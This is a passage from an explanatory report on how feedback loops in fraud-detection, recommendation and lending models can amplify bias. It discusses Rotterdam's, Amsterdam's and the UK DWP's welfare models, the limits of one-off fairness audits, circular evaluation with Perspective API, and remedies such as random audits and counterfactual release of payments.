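Training on past investigations can produce such differences even when the groups are equally honest. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have broken the rules. The office investigates men at random but women only after a credible tip, and finds violations among 10% of the men and 30% of the women it investigates. A model trained on these results, without data on why the office opened each case, will rate women as three times as risky. Rotterdam's differences may have had other causes.

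The Rotterdam investigation is strong evidence of unequal treatment at one point in time, because the journalists could run the actual model. It also showed that a feedback loop was possible, since the model was trained on past investigations and used to select new ones. But the journalists analysed only one version. To show amplification, they would have needed to measure the same group differences in that version and in at least one successor trained on the cases it selected.

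### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's problems. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications to help the city decide which needed a closer look. It used only 15 inputs and left out gender and nationality. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* followed the project and published their account in 2025.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality was not an input. Other characteristics can carry much of the same information. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some records count more than others, and the difference between nationalities shrank in their tests.

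In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also failed to improve on the caseworkers' selections, and the city abandoned the project that November.

Reweighting can balance only the records that exist. Amsterdam's records described people officials had already chosen to investigate, but the live model scored everyone who applied, so a correction fitted to the first population may not hold in the second. This difference probably explains part of the pilot's results, though the pilot was so short that chance may also have affected the figures for particular groups.

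The bias reversed direction between the tests and the pilot, but the city did not retrain the model on the pilot's findings, so the reversal was not a change over rounds of retraining. The Amsterdam case therefore provides two measurements of unequal treatment, one before live use and one during it, and a design that would have permitted a loop if the city had continued. The result still suggests that a single correction before launch may not be enough to break a loop.

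### The UK's model for benefit advances

The best-documented official case is a model run by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model scores these requests, and a DWP employee reviews those it classifies as high risk before approving or refusing them.

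An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 had already found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported the findings after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish an analysis of bias.

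DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in each group for review and how often the reviewer then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A value of 1 means the group had the same rate as its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
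|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

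The figure of 49, though alarming, concerns only 0.1% of the data, because people over 65 can normally receive Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a transfer from an older benefit. The figure also limits how many people the model affects. Since no group can have a referral rate above 100%, the rate for people aged 35 to 44 can't have been higher than about 2% (100% divided by 49).

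The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more serious. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. Per application, the older group must therefore have had at least 2.8 times as many referrals that ended in approval. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

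### When both ratios point the same way

DWP considers a result good when the two ratios are consistent. If the model refers a group more often and those referrals are also more often correct, DWP takes this as a sign that the model's referrals reflect risk. It judged the results for couples to be good because both of their ratios are below 1.

That judgement is hard to defend, because the model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, but a couple's referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct. Suppose the model refers 100 in every 10,000 single claimants and 25 of those referrals are correct, leaving 75 wrong ones. By DWP's ratios, it would refer 83 in every 10,000 couples and about five of those referrals would be correct, leaving 78 wrong ones, slightly more than for single claimants. The gap would be wider if more than 25% of single claimants' referrals were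 correct, and would reverse if fewer than about 21% were. DWP does not publish that percentage.

Reviewers refused about the same share of referred applications from UK and non-UK nationals, which suggests that the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals partly reflected a real difference in the applications. But the model also sent legitimate non-UK applicants for review more than twice as often as legitimate UK applicants. DWP adds that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble those of a group the fraudster doesn't belong to. The difference could therefore arise without any group being less honest, but honest applicants whose requests resemble the fraudulent ones would still be referred more often.

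Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test in the assessment. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have supplied the information, and too few of the people the model referred had answered the voluntary equality questions. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

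In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry without further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it said it was satisfied, from data it had seen in confidence, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that the citizens it protects faced no greater risk of disadvantage. This conclusion and DWP's figures can both be right, because the ratio of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals, not only Europeans, and a model that leaves out nationality can still produce unequal referral rates, as Amsterdam discovered.

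### Could the UK model's bias grow?

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* entry in the government's register of algorithms, published in December 2025, confirms that the model learns from the outcomes of past advances. DWP retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. Some of the outcomes available for retraining exist because an earlier version referred the application, so the design permits a feedback loop.

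It is less clear whether that loop would amplify a bias than it is in the urn model, where the log omits every check that found nothing. DWP's reviewers also approve advances, so if the model refers a group too often and developers train on the approvals, the training data will include evidence that the group's scores are too high. For example, reviewers approved a relatively large share of the referred requests from people aged 55 to 65, so retraining on both outcomes should lower that group's scores.

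Mistakes in the other direction are harder to correct. If the model underestimates the risk in a group, it refers few of that group's requests for review and produces little data on the rest. DWP does send reviewers a random sample of requests that the model classed as low risk, partly to find frauds it missed. Neither Dutch project is known to have had a similar safeguard. But the sample's effect on the feedback loop depends on whether developers use those outcomes in training and give them enough weight. DWP has withheld the description of its training data, saying it could help fraudsters.

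The two fairness analyses do not show the bias growing either. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes the bias as consistent, which would mean it persisted rather than grew. Even persistence is difficult to quantify, because the measures changed. The 2024 analysis covered disability and marital status, while the 2025 assessment used reported illness and joint claims, which DWP warned against treating as substitutes. DWP also called its method experimental.

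DWP promised to repeat the analysis after retraining. In July 2026 it wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Measuring effectiveness alone would not show whether the model had become more biased, since a model can catch more fraud while its errors become more concentrated in one group. It would be more useful to compare the same ratios for the same groups before and after each retraining.

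### Do human reviewers break the loop?

DWP calls human review the ultimate safeguard, because the model cannot refuse anyone an advance. Reviewers do not see a risk score, are not told that the model made the referral, and receive control cases mixed in with the high-risk ones. The median delay for legitimate applicants whom the model refers is one day.

Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners tend to rely too heavily on risk scores and look for familiar patterns, a well-known weakness of human oversight. DWP's design guards against over-reliance better than a screen that displays "high risk" beside a claimant's name, because reviewers who never see the score can't copy it.

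Reviewers still can't correct the choice of whom to review. If the model refers one group more than twice as often, even perfect reviewers will spend more than twice as much effort on that group, and they can't discover fraud in requests they don't receive. Human review reduces the harm from a mistaken referral but doesn't make the referrals representative.

The reviewers also create the labels, because DWP counts an advance as fraudulent when a reviewer refuses it. A refusal may be wrong. Suppose the model refers 100 people from a group and ten are fraudsters. Reviewers catch all ten, but they also refuse nine of the 90 honest applicants because their foreign documents are hard to verify. The data would then record 19 frauds instead of ten. The fairness assessment would treat the nine mistakes as correct referrals, and a retrained model could learn to refer more people like them.

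An honest applicant who is rejected can apply again or appeal, so some mistakes may be discovered. Discovering them would help the next model only if someone corrected the original label.

### Does targeting save money?

DWP also defends the model as a way to protect public money without checking everyone. Until it had the model and other data-driven controls, it required claimants to attend an appointment in person to get an advance. Honest claimants are considerably better off with a system that leaves most people alone.

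The model's own savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official, put them at less than £5 million over three years from about 7,000 refused requests, or at most about £700 per refusal. Trendall calculates that the refusals were less than 0.2% of applications a year. DWP did not tell his publication whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

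DWP says the model has contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of advances fraud. Schofield's letter gives a range of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. The ranges overlap so much that fraud could have fallen sharply or not at all between those years. DWP also introduced other controls, and Schofield credits the larger, indirect savings to the controls as a whole.

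The model is said to be about three times as effective as random selection because the share of its referrals that reviewers confirm as fraud is 2.9 times the share in a control sample. DWP says it made this sample by combining random low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, with the same fraud rate as the model's referrals overall, the ratio could not exceed 2 even if no low-risk request were fraudulent. The 2.9 figure makes more sense if DWP sampled the same fraction of each category, or weighted the results to represent all requests.

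In that case, the figure gives a rough idea of how often the model is right. DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error is £60 million out of £800 million in advances, or 7.5%. If the share of requests that are fraudulent is no higher than that, and the reviewers apply a similar definition, at most about 22% of referrals are correct, roughly three times the underlying rate, and nearly four in five people referred are legitimate. The model could still be well worth using, because a one-day delay is a modest burden, but it matters a good deal who is wrongly referred.

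### From advances to reviews of existing claims

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures for any model.

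Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation. In a Targeted Case Review, DWP checks whether someone is receiving the right amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the claimant may be getting too much or too little, or the review may uncover possible fraud. A model can therefore select a claim for review, and staff who find something suspicious can pass it to investigators. The model would not have referred the claim directly, but it would have influenced which claims could reach an investigator.

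Whether a check contributes to a feedback loop depends more on whether its result becomes training data than on what the check is called. If DWP trains later versions of the model on the outcomes of reviews that the model selected, the labels will be selective in the same way as a fraud investigator's. The reported test does not show that DWP will do this or that the model treats any group unfairly.

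It marks a change of practice, because in December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select cases for Targeted Case Reviews (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). It also involves much more money. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the savings from these reviews at £581 million over three years, more than 100 times the direct savings from the advances model.

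The case for better targeting is also stronger here. The auditors report that only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so the other 80% of reviews troubled people whose payments were right. A good model could reduce that number. The reviews that DWP completed before the minister's answer in December 2024 also give it a large set of outcomes from cases that no risk-scoring algorithm selected. These reviews concentrate on claims that DWP considers at risk of being wrong, so they are not a random sample. But if DWP keeps them separate from the cases that the new model picks, it can use them as a baseline for measuring any drift.

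## Why an evaluation at one moment misses the effect

Most of the fraud-model audits described above tested one version of a model once. Such a test can be accurate for that day and still miss bias amplification. There is no earlier or later result to compare it with. The test data often come from the system's own log, which lacks the cases the system never selected. The test may also report only an average, which can stay flat while the model treats one group worse and worse.

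### Four rounds that pass the usual tests

Suppose an insurer has two groups of 10,000 claimants, A and B, and 5% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. The insurer can check 1,000 claims per round and picks them at random within each group. In the first round, it checks 600 claims from A and 400 from B. Developers then retrain the fraud model on that round's findings alone, and the model divides the next 1,000 checks in proportion to the square of the number of frauds found in each group.

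Leaving chance aside, the first round uncovers 30 frauds in A and 20 in B. A's share of the next checks is therefore 30²/(30² + 20²), or 69%. This is the generalized urn rule with an exponent of two, which is high enough that one area ends up with all the checks.

| Round | A's share of checks | Frauds found in A and B | Hit rate in A and B | Innocent people checked in A | Innocent people checked in B |
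|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30 and 20 | 5% and 5% | 570 | 380 |
| 2 | 69% | 35 and 15 | 5% and 5% | 658 | 292 |
| 3 | 84% | 42 and 8 | 5% and 5% | 793 | 157 |
| 4 | 96% | 48 and 2 | 5% and 5% | 914 | 36 |

The insurer finds about 50 frauds in every round. The hit rate is the same in both groups, so the model passes a test of equal precision each time. If a check counts as a prediction of fraud, overall accuracy also stays the same, because the model correctly classifies about 18,100 of the 20,000 claimants, or 90.5%, in every round. But by the fourth round, an honest claimant in A is about 26 times as likely to be checked as an honest claimant in B, a disparity that running the same tests more often would not reveal.

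### Growing, steady or shrinking

A snapshot of selection rates would do better, because in the second round it would show that the insurer checked 6.9% of A's claimants and only 3.1% of B's. But it could not show whether the gap was growing, because two other insurers could have identical figures in that round. One that divided checks in simple proportion to the frauds found might have had the same split for years. One that followed the square root of the counts could have reached that split on its way down from 84% to 50%.

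The snapshot also could not show whether A deserved the extra checks unless the reader knew how the insurer chose the claims. Here the insurer picked claims at random within each group, so 5% is an estimate of each group's fraud rate, and the equal rates indicate that A did not deserve more checks. Real fraud offices usually check the claims with the highest scores. Suppose investigators had checked the riskiest 692 claims in A and the riskiest 308 in B, and 5% of each were fraudulent. The same hit rates would then suggest that A did have more risky claims, since investigators went much further down the list there and still found fraud as often.

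Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. When groups really differ, even the best possible model usually performs differently on them, so equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. When the data come from selected cases, comparing groups may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about the selection. For example, the best model for the selected cases also works for the rest if selection depended only on information the model uses, but it may not if investigators also acted on tip-offs that were not among the model's inputs.

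Chance can also produce a gap that later disappears. In a mathematical model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages drift apart at random and then come back together. If one group has even a very small advantage from network effects, the gap can last. A single measurement taken while the groups are apart would not distinguish a temporary gap from a lasting one.

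*Emerging algorithmic bias* used real patient records to track gaps in model performance between groups. The researchers trained models on 2013 data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, covering about 1.7 million operations. The gaps drifted both in the original models and in versions updated to maintain overall performance. During periods of drift, updating sometimes closed a gap and sometimes widened it. The study did not isolate a feedback loop, and changes in patients or care could also have moved the gaps. But it shows that updating a model to keep it accurate overall doesn't guarantee that it stays fair.

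### Cases that the test data leave out

One fairness test, known as equality of opportunity, compares true positive rates. For the insurer, this is the share of each group's fraudsters whom the model selects for a check. In the first round, the rate is 6% in group A and 4% in group B, and by the fourth it is 9.6% and 0.4%. The test would reveal this growing gap only if the insurer knew about the frauds it had missed. If it used only the claims it had checked, the rate would be 100% in both groups, because every fraudster in that data had been selected for a check.

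*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equality of opportunity gap is always zero when an evaluator measures it only on selected cases, whatever the model does. For two other common measures of fairness, a zero gap among the selected cases does not guarantee a zero gap in the whole population.

An evaluator can instead guess the missing outcomes, but this introduces a different error. Let $r$ be the share of a group that the insurer did not check, and $\epsilon$ the average error in the guesses about those people. For a comparison of fraud rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

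$$\text{observed gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_A\epsilon_A-r_B\epsilon_B).$$

Suppose the insurer records every unchecked claim as honest. Since 5% of these claims are fraudulent, $\epsilon$ is −0.05 in both groups. In the first round, $r$ is 0.94 in A and 0.96 in B, so the observed gap is 0.1 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. By the fourth round, the recorded fraud rates are 0.48% in A and 0.02% in B. An evaluator who used these records as ground truth would conclude that the model was right to concentrate on A.

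Even when the guesses are equally good in both groups, as they are here, they can distort the comparison, because the insurer has to guess more often in one group than in the other. The true gap is guaranteed to be at most two points if the observed gap and the error term in brackets are each at most one point. The insurer can easily check the observed gap, but the error term depends on outcomes it doesn't have.

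An audit may also lack information about group membership. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) examines delays in recording people's race and finds that these delays are one reason a one-time audit may miss a disparity. It also warns that healthcare providers could take advantage of the delays, deliberately or not, to get better audit results.

### Averages that hide a slice

The insurer's overall accuracy stays at 90.5% over the four rounds, but its accuracy falls from 89.6% to 86.3% for group A and rises from 91.4% to 94.7% for group B. Measuring each group separately reveals the change, but B's higher accuracy can mislead. It rises only because 95% of B's claimants are honest and the model now flags almost none of them, and the model also misses almost all of B's fraudsters.

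*Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a partly automated recruitment service run by Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Overall, the service treated groups about equally, but the audit found substantial disparities between stages of recruitment, demographic groups and employment sectors. The results also varied over time, so a single audit's result could have depended on its date. The audit does not attribute this variation to a feedback loop.

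### Circular evaluation and Perspective API

An evaluation is circular when the tool that helped create a model's training data also grades the model. A mistake in the tool then affects both the model and the test, so the test cannot reveal it. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a well-documented case. Since 2017 it has scored text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

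*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service. Researchers used it to filter training data for language models in 29 of the papers and to evaluate such models in 61. They also used its scores as labels to train toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), one of the most influential benchmarks, counted a prompt as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5.

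In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. If a developer removes such sentences from the training data, the new model will write fewer of them and Perspective will rate it as less toxic, so the original mistake improves the model's score. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often.

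An earlier study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), included an outside check. The researchers trained a language model on web pages that Perspective had filtered. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. They then generated 25 continuations of each of a set of harmless prompts and measured the share of prompts for which Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic. The filter cut this share from 44% to 17%, and a second filter on the model's outputs reduced it to 1%.

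Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, so the automatic scores had some value. But after strong filtering, the raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. The models had also become worse at producing text about marginalized groups and in their dialects, which the toxicity scores did not measure.

The scoring tool can also change between tests. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the same benchmark prompts with a later version of Perspective, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. When the stored outputs of 37 language models were rescored, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, though its text had not changed. Two evaluations on different dates could therefore show an improvement that came entirely from the tool.

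Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circular use amplified Perspective's errors, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative and that they did not measure growth. Perspective's scores were also used to train other models rather than Perspective itself, so this is not the simple loop in which a model selects its own next training data. The case is strong evidence that a test can miss a bias, but not that the bias grew. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which gave favourable results, had a related weakness, as would Meta's proposed screening of releases with its heart-reaction model.

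### Fair in one step, different later

A model can also pass a fairness test with complete data and an independent grader, and still have unequal effects later. In the standard example, a bank lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how one round of lending changes each group's average score. It compares a bank that only maximizes profit with banks that must also meet one of two fairness rules. One rule requires equal lending rates in the two groups. The other, equality of opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

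Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the expected score of people with more than a two-in-three chance of repaying and lowers it for people with less. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a good loan, a profit-maximizing bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A fairness rule might require it to accept a lower chance in the disadvantaged group. Borrowers with a 75% chance would still gain on average, but those with a 60% chance would lose an average of 10 points. An evaluation on the day of lending can show that the bank satisfies the rule, but it misses this harm because borrowers haven't defaulted yet.

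Liu and colleagues proved that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, unconstrained profit maximization never lowers it. Experiments with US credit scores from 2003 matched these predictions. The researchers also found that the fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

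In 2020, Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues extended the model to many rounds. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that a lender following equality of opportunity left a wider gap in credit scores than one that maximized profit, but also gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans. Whether that group was better off depends on whether the credit gap or the additional loans matter more.

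Equal true positive rates at every step also did not produce equal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of good applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 100 good applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 80% of A's good applicants but only 60% of B's. The lender would pass the test in both years, so repeating it each year would not reveal the gap unless someone also calculated the rates for the whole period.

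More recent simulations let people decide whether to apply. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) modelled 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men wealthier at the start. Groups with more wealth and more past approvals applied more often. A lender trained to follow equality of opportunity soon met its target, after which the rule barely affected its decisions. Men eventually made four times as many applications as women, and the share of women who received a loan in each period declined. The final wealth gap was 1,087 units, close to the 1,181 under a lender that only maximized profit.

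Palit and colleagues also tested a lender penalized directly for the wealth gap. The penalty reduced the gap to about 47 units, and the lender still made roughly two-thirds of the maximum profit. To use such a rule, a real lender would need to know the wealth of people it had refused and people who had never applied.

In the newer simulation, the profit-maximizing lender was about as harmful as the one that followed equality of opportunity, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had found it less harmful. The difference may come from what happens after a default. A default lowers the borrower's credit score in the earlier simulation but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged in the newer one. Lending to people who are unlikely to repay therefore can't make them poorer in the newer simulation, which removes the main harm that Liu and colleagues identified.

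People who stop applying also disappear from the test data. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated applicants who could give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fared. A fairness test of only the remaining applicants would miss those who had given up, so a lender could look fairer than it was.

All these long-run results depend on assumptions about how people respond. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports another 2020 study, in which the same fairness rule could have opposite effects. It helped when acceptance mainly gave people an advantage, but not when it mainly reduced their motivation to improve. The simulations are good evidence that passing a test today does not guarantee a fair result later, but they can't predict the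 effect of a particular bank's rule.

### When a single test is enough

Srinivasan accepts that a test on a fixed dataset may be adequate in simple environments. It is adequate when the model stays fixed, the outcome of every test case is known, and the test cases are a random sample of those the model will handle. For example, suppose a postal service uses a model to read handwritten postcodes and never retrains it. Staff take a random sample of envelopes and find the right answers by reading the postcodes themselves. The model's readings don't affect how people write. One test can then give a reliable error rate, including for different kinds of handwriting if the sample is large enough.

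An insurer can still learn from a single test on a random sample of claims whose outcomes are all known. In the worked example, it would find about 5% fraud in both groups, which would show that the extra checks on group A were unwarranted. To find out whether the bias was growing, the insurer would have to compare selection rates before and after retraining.

Even a model that is never updated needs retesting if the cases it handles change. Gaps between groups also drifted in the surgical models that the researchers left unchanged, so a good result from 2014 would not have shown that those models were still fair in 2023.

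## Independent labels and repeated subgroup measurement

Testing a model on a random sample of cases requires outcomes that its log does not contain. To get them, the operator has to investigate claims that look innocent, show videos that the recommender would not have chosen, or let through payments that look fraudulent. Tax authorities, video platforms and payment companies have all done this.

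### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the returns it audits using rules, risk scores or examiners' judgement. Every year it also audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax people underreport. These research audits cover a return almost line by line and made up about 2% of audits of 2014 returns.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used random audits to find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They had data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They needed the random audits only to explain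 this gap, not to measure it, because the IRS already knows whom it audited.

One possible explanation was that Black taxpayers underreported more tax. Ordinary audits cannot settle this, because their labels are selective. For group $j$ and an amount of underreporting $k$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{audit}\mid j,k)=\frac{\Pr(k\mid \text{audit},j)\,\Pr(\text{audit}\mid j)}{\Pr(k\mid j)}.$$

Ordinary audits supply the numerator of the fraction. The denominator is the share of the whole group that underreports by that amount, which has to be estimated from a random sample. To get one, Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014. They concentrated on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, because most of the racial gap arose among them. They estimated that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other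 claimants at every level of underreporting.

Because the random audits showed the outcome for every return in the sample, the researchers could also simulate selection rules the IRS had not used. Each rule in the table selects about 1.45% of the credit's claimants for audit.

| Returns audited | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
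| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had pursued the largest sums, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. Its main programme for these returns looked for overclaimed credits instead, and Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the racial disparity in audits to that choice. Prediction errors probably add to the disparity, because it is wider when the simulation uses a model's predictions of the overclaims than when it uses the true amounts. Changing the target would cost the IRS more, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. According to CSSP, an American social policy organisation,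 the head of the IRS later confirmed the findings and promised changes.

The study shows how random checks can test whether a difference in risk explains a difference in treatment. Without that test, a growing gap in audit rates could always be attributed to growing risk. The study is not evidence of a feedback loop, because its estimates for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 were comparable to those for 2014, which looks like persistence, and it did not follow successive versions of a selection model.

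### Videos shown at random

A recommender can get independent labels by including a few random items in its recommendations. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou did this for about two weeks in April and May 2022. Each time the app recommended a list of videos to a selected user, it had a fixed chance of replacing one of them with a random video from a pool of 7,583. The users did not know about the replacements. The app recorded 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time.

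Two older and much smaller datasets, Yahoo! R3 and Coat, came from asking people to rate random songs and coats.

| Dataset | People | Items | Random exposures | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 | 54 |
| Coat | 290 | 300 | 4,640 | 15 |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | 156 |

With data like these, a platform can distinguish popularity bias from deserved popularity, which the commercial field experiments could not do. Suppose film A gets 55% of the exposure and film B gets 45%. If people shown the films at random like both equally often, A's lead is bias. If they like A more, some or all of its lead may be deserved.

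Over a month that included the experiment, Kuaishou users who were shown random videos received about 270 ordinary recommendations for every random one, so the random videos probably reduced their enjoyment only slightly. But coverage was limited too. Nearly all of the 32 million videos in the wider dataset had no chance of being shown at random. Gao and colleagues also dropped anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which left 27,285 of more than 200,000 users, so the data describe heavy users best.

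All three datasets come from a single period of collection. To measure amplification, a platform would have to keep inserting random items while it retrained the recommender.

### Releasing payments that look fraudulent

The payment company Stripe scores every payment for fraud risk, but deliberately lets through some that its model would have blocked. Manapat explains why in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018. A blocked payment has no outcome, so Stripe could not tell how many of its blocks were mistakes or what would happen if it blocked fewer payments. It was also training each new model on data from which the previous model had removed much of the fraud. Manapat says that a model built the same way a year later performed much worse than the first. Fraudsters had changed their methods, but he says this did not explain so large a drop.

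The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would block. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures and does not give Stripe's real release rate. In the example, the model scores 100,000 of a million payments above its blocking threshold. The company lets 5,000 of these through and later learns that 4,000 were fraudulent, so about 80% of its blocks are correct.

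To estimate the totals, the company counts each released payment 20 times, because it stands for 20 payments that the model wanted to block. More generally, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the company allows payment $i$, let $R_i$ be 1 if it does so and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the payment is fraudulent. The estimated number of frauds is

$$\hat T=\sum_i \frac{R_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

On average $R_i$ equals $\pi_i$, so the two cancel and the average of $\hat T$ is $\sum_i y_i$, the true number of frauds. In the example, the 4,000 released frauds represent 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 scored below the threshold and went through as normal, so the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. It also wrongly blocks about 20,000 legitimate payments.

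Manapat uses the same weights in training. Without them, the model would train on a log of 905,000 payments with known outcomes, of which 14,000, or 1.5%, were fraudulent. The weights raise the fraud rate to the correct 9%.

Stripe prefers to release more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. A payment might have a 30% chance of release at a score of 55, 20% at 65 and one in 10,000 at 100. Each payment then has its own weight, and the system has to record the probability of release when it makes the decision. Stripe can also use the data to test other thresholds, such as blocking only above 62, without putting them into operation.

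The calculation treats payments as independent, but a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

### When weighting fails

Weighting works only if every case has some chance of selection. Suppose the company blocks 100,000 payments and never releases any of the 20,000 from one country, of which 12,000 are fraudulent. The other 80,000 include 68,000 frauds. A weighted estimate would leave the country out and give a total of 68,000 frauds instead of 80,000. If the company assumed that the country resembled the rest, it would estimate 85,000. Releasing more payments from elsewhere would not correct either estimate. In that country, 40% of blocked payments are legitimate, compared with 15% elsewhere, so the company would have no data on the group with the higher rate of wrongful blocks.

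Very small chances of selection cause a different problem. If the company decides on each release separately, the variance of the estimated number of frauds is

$$\sum_i y_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}.$$

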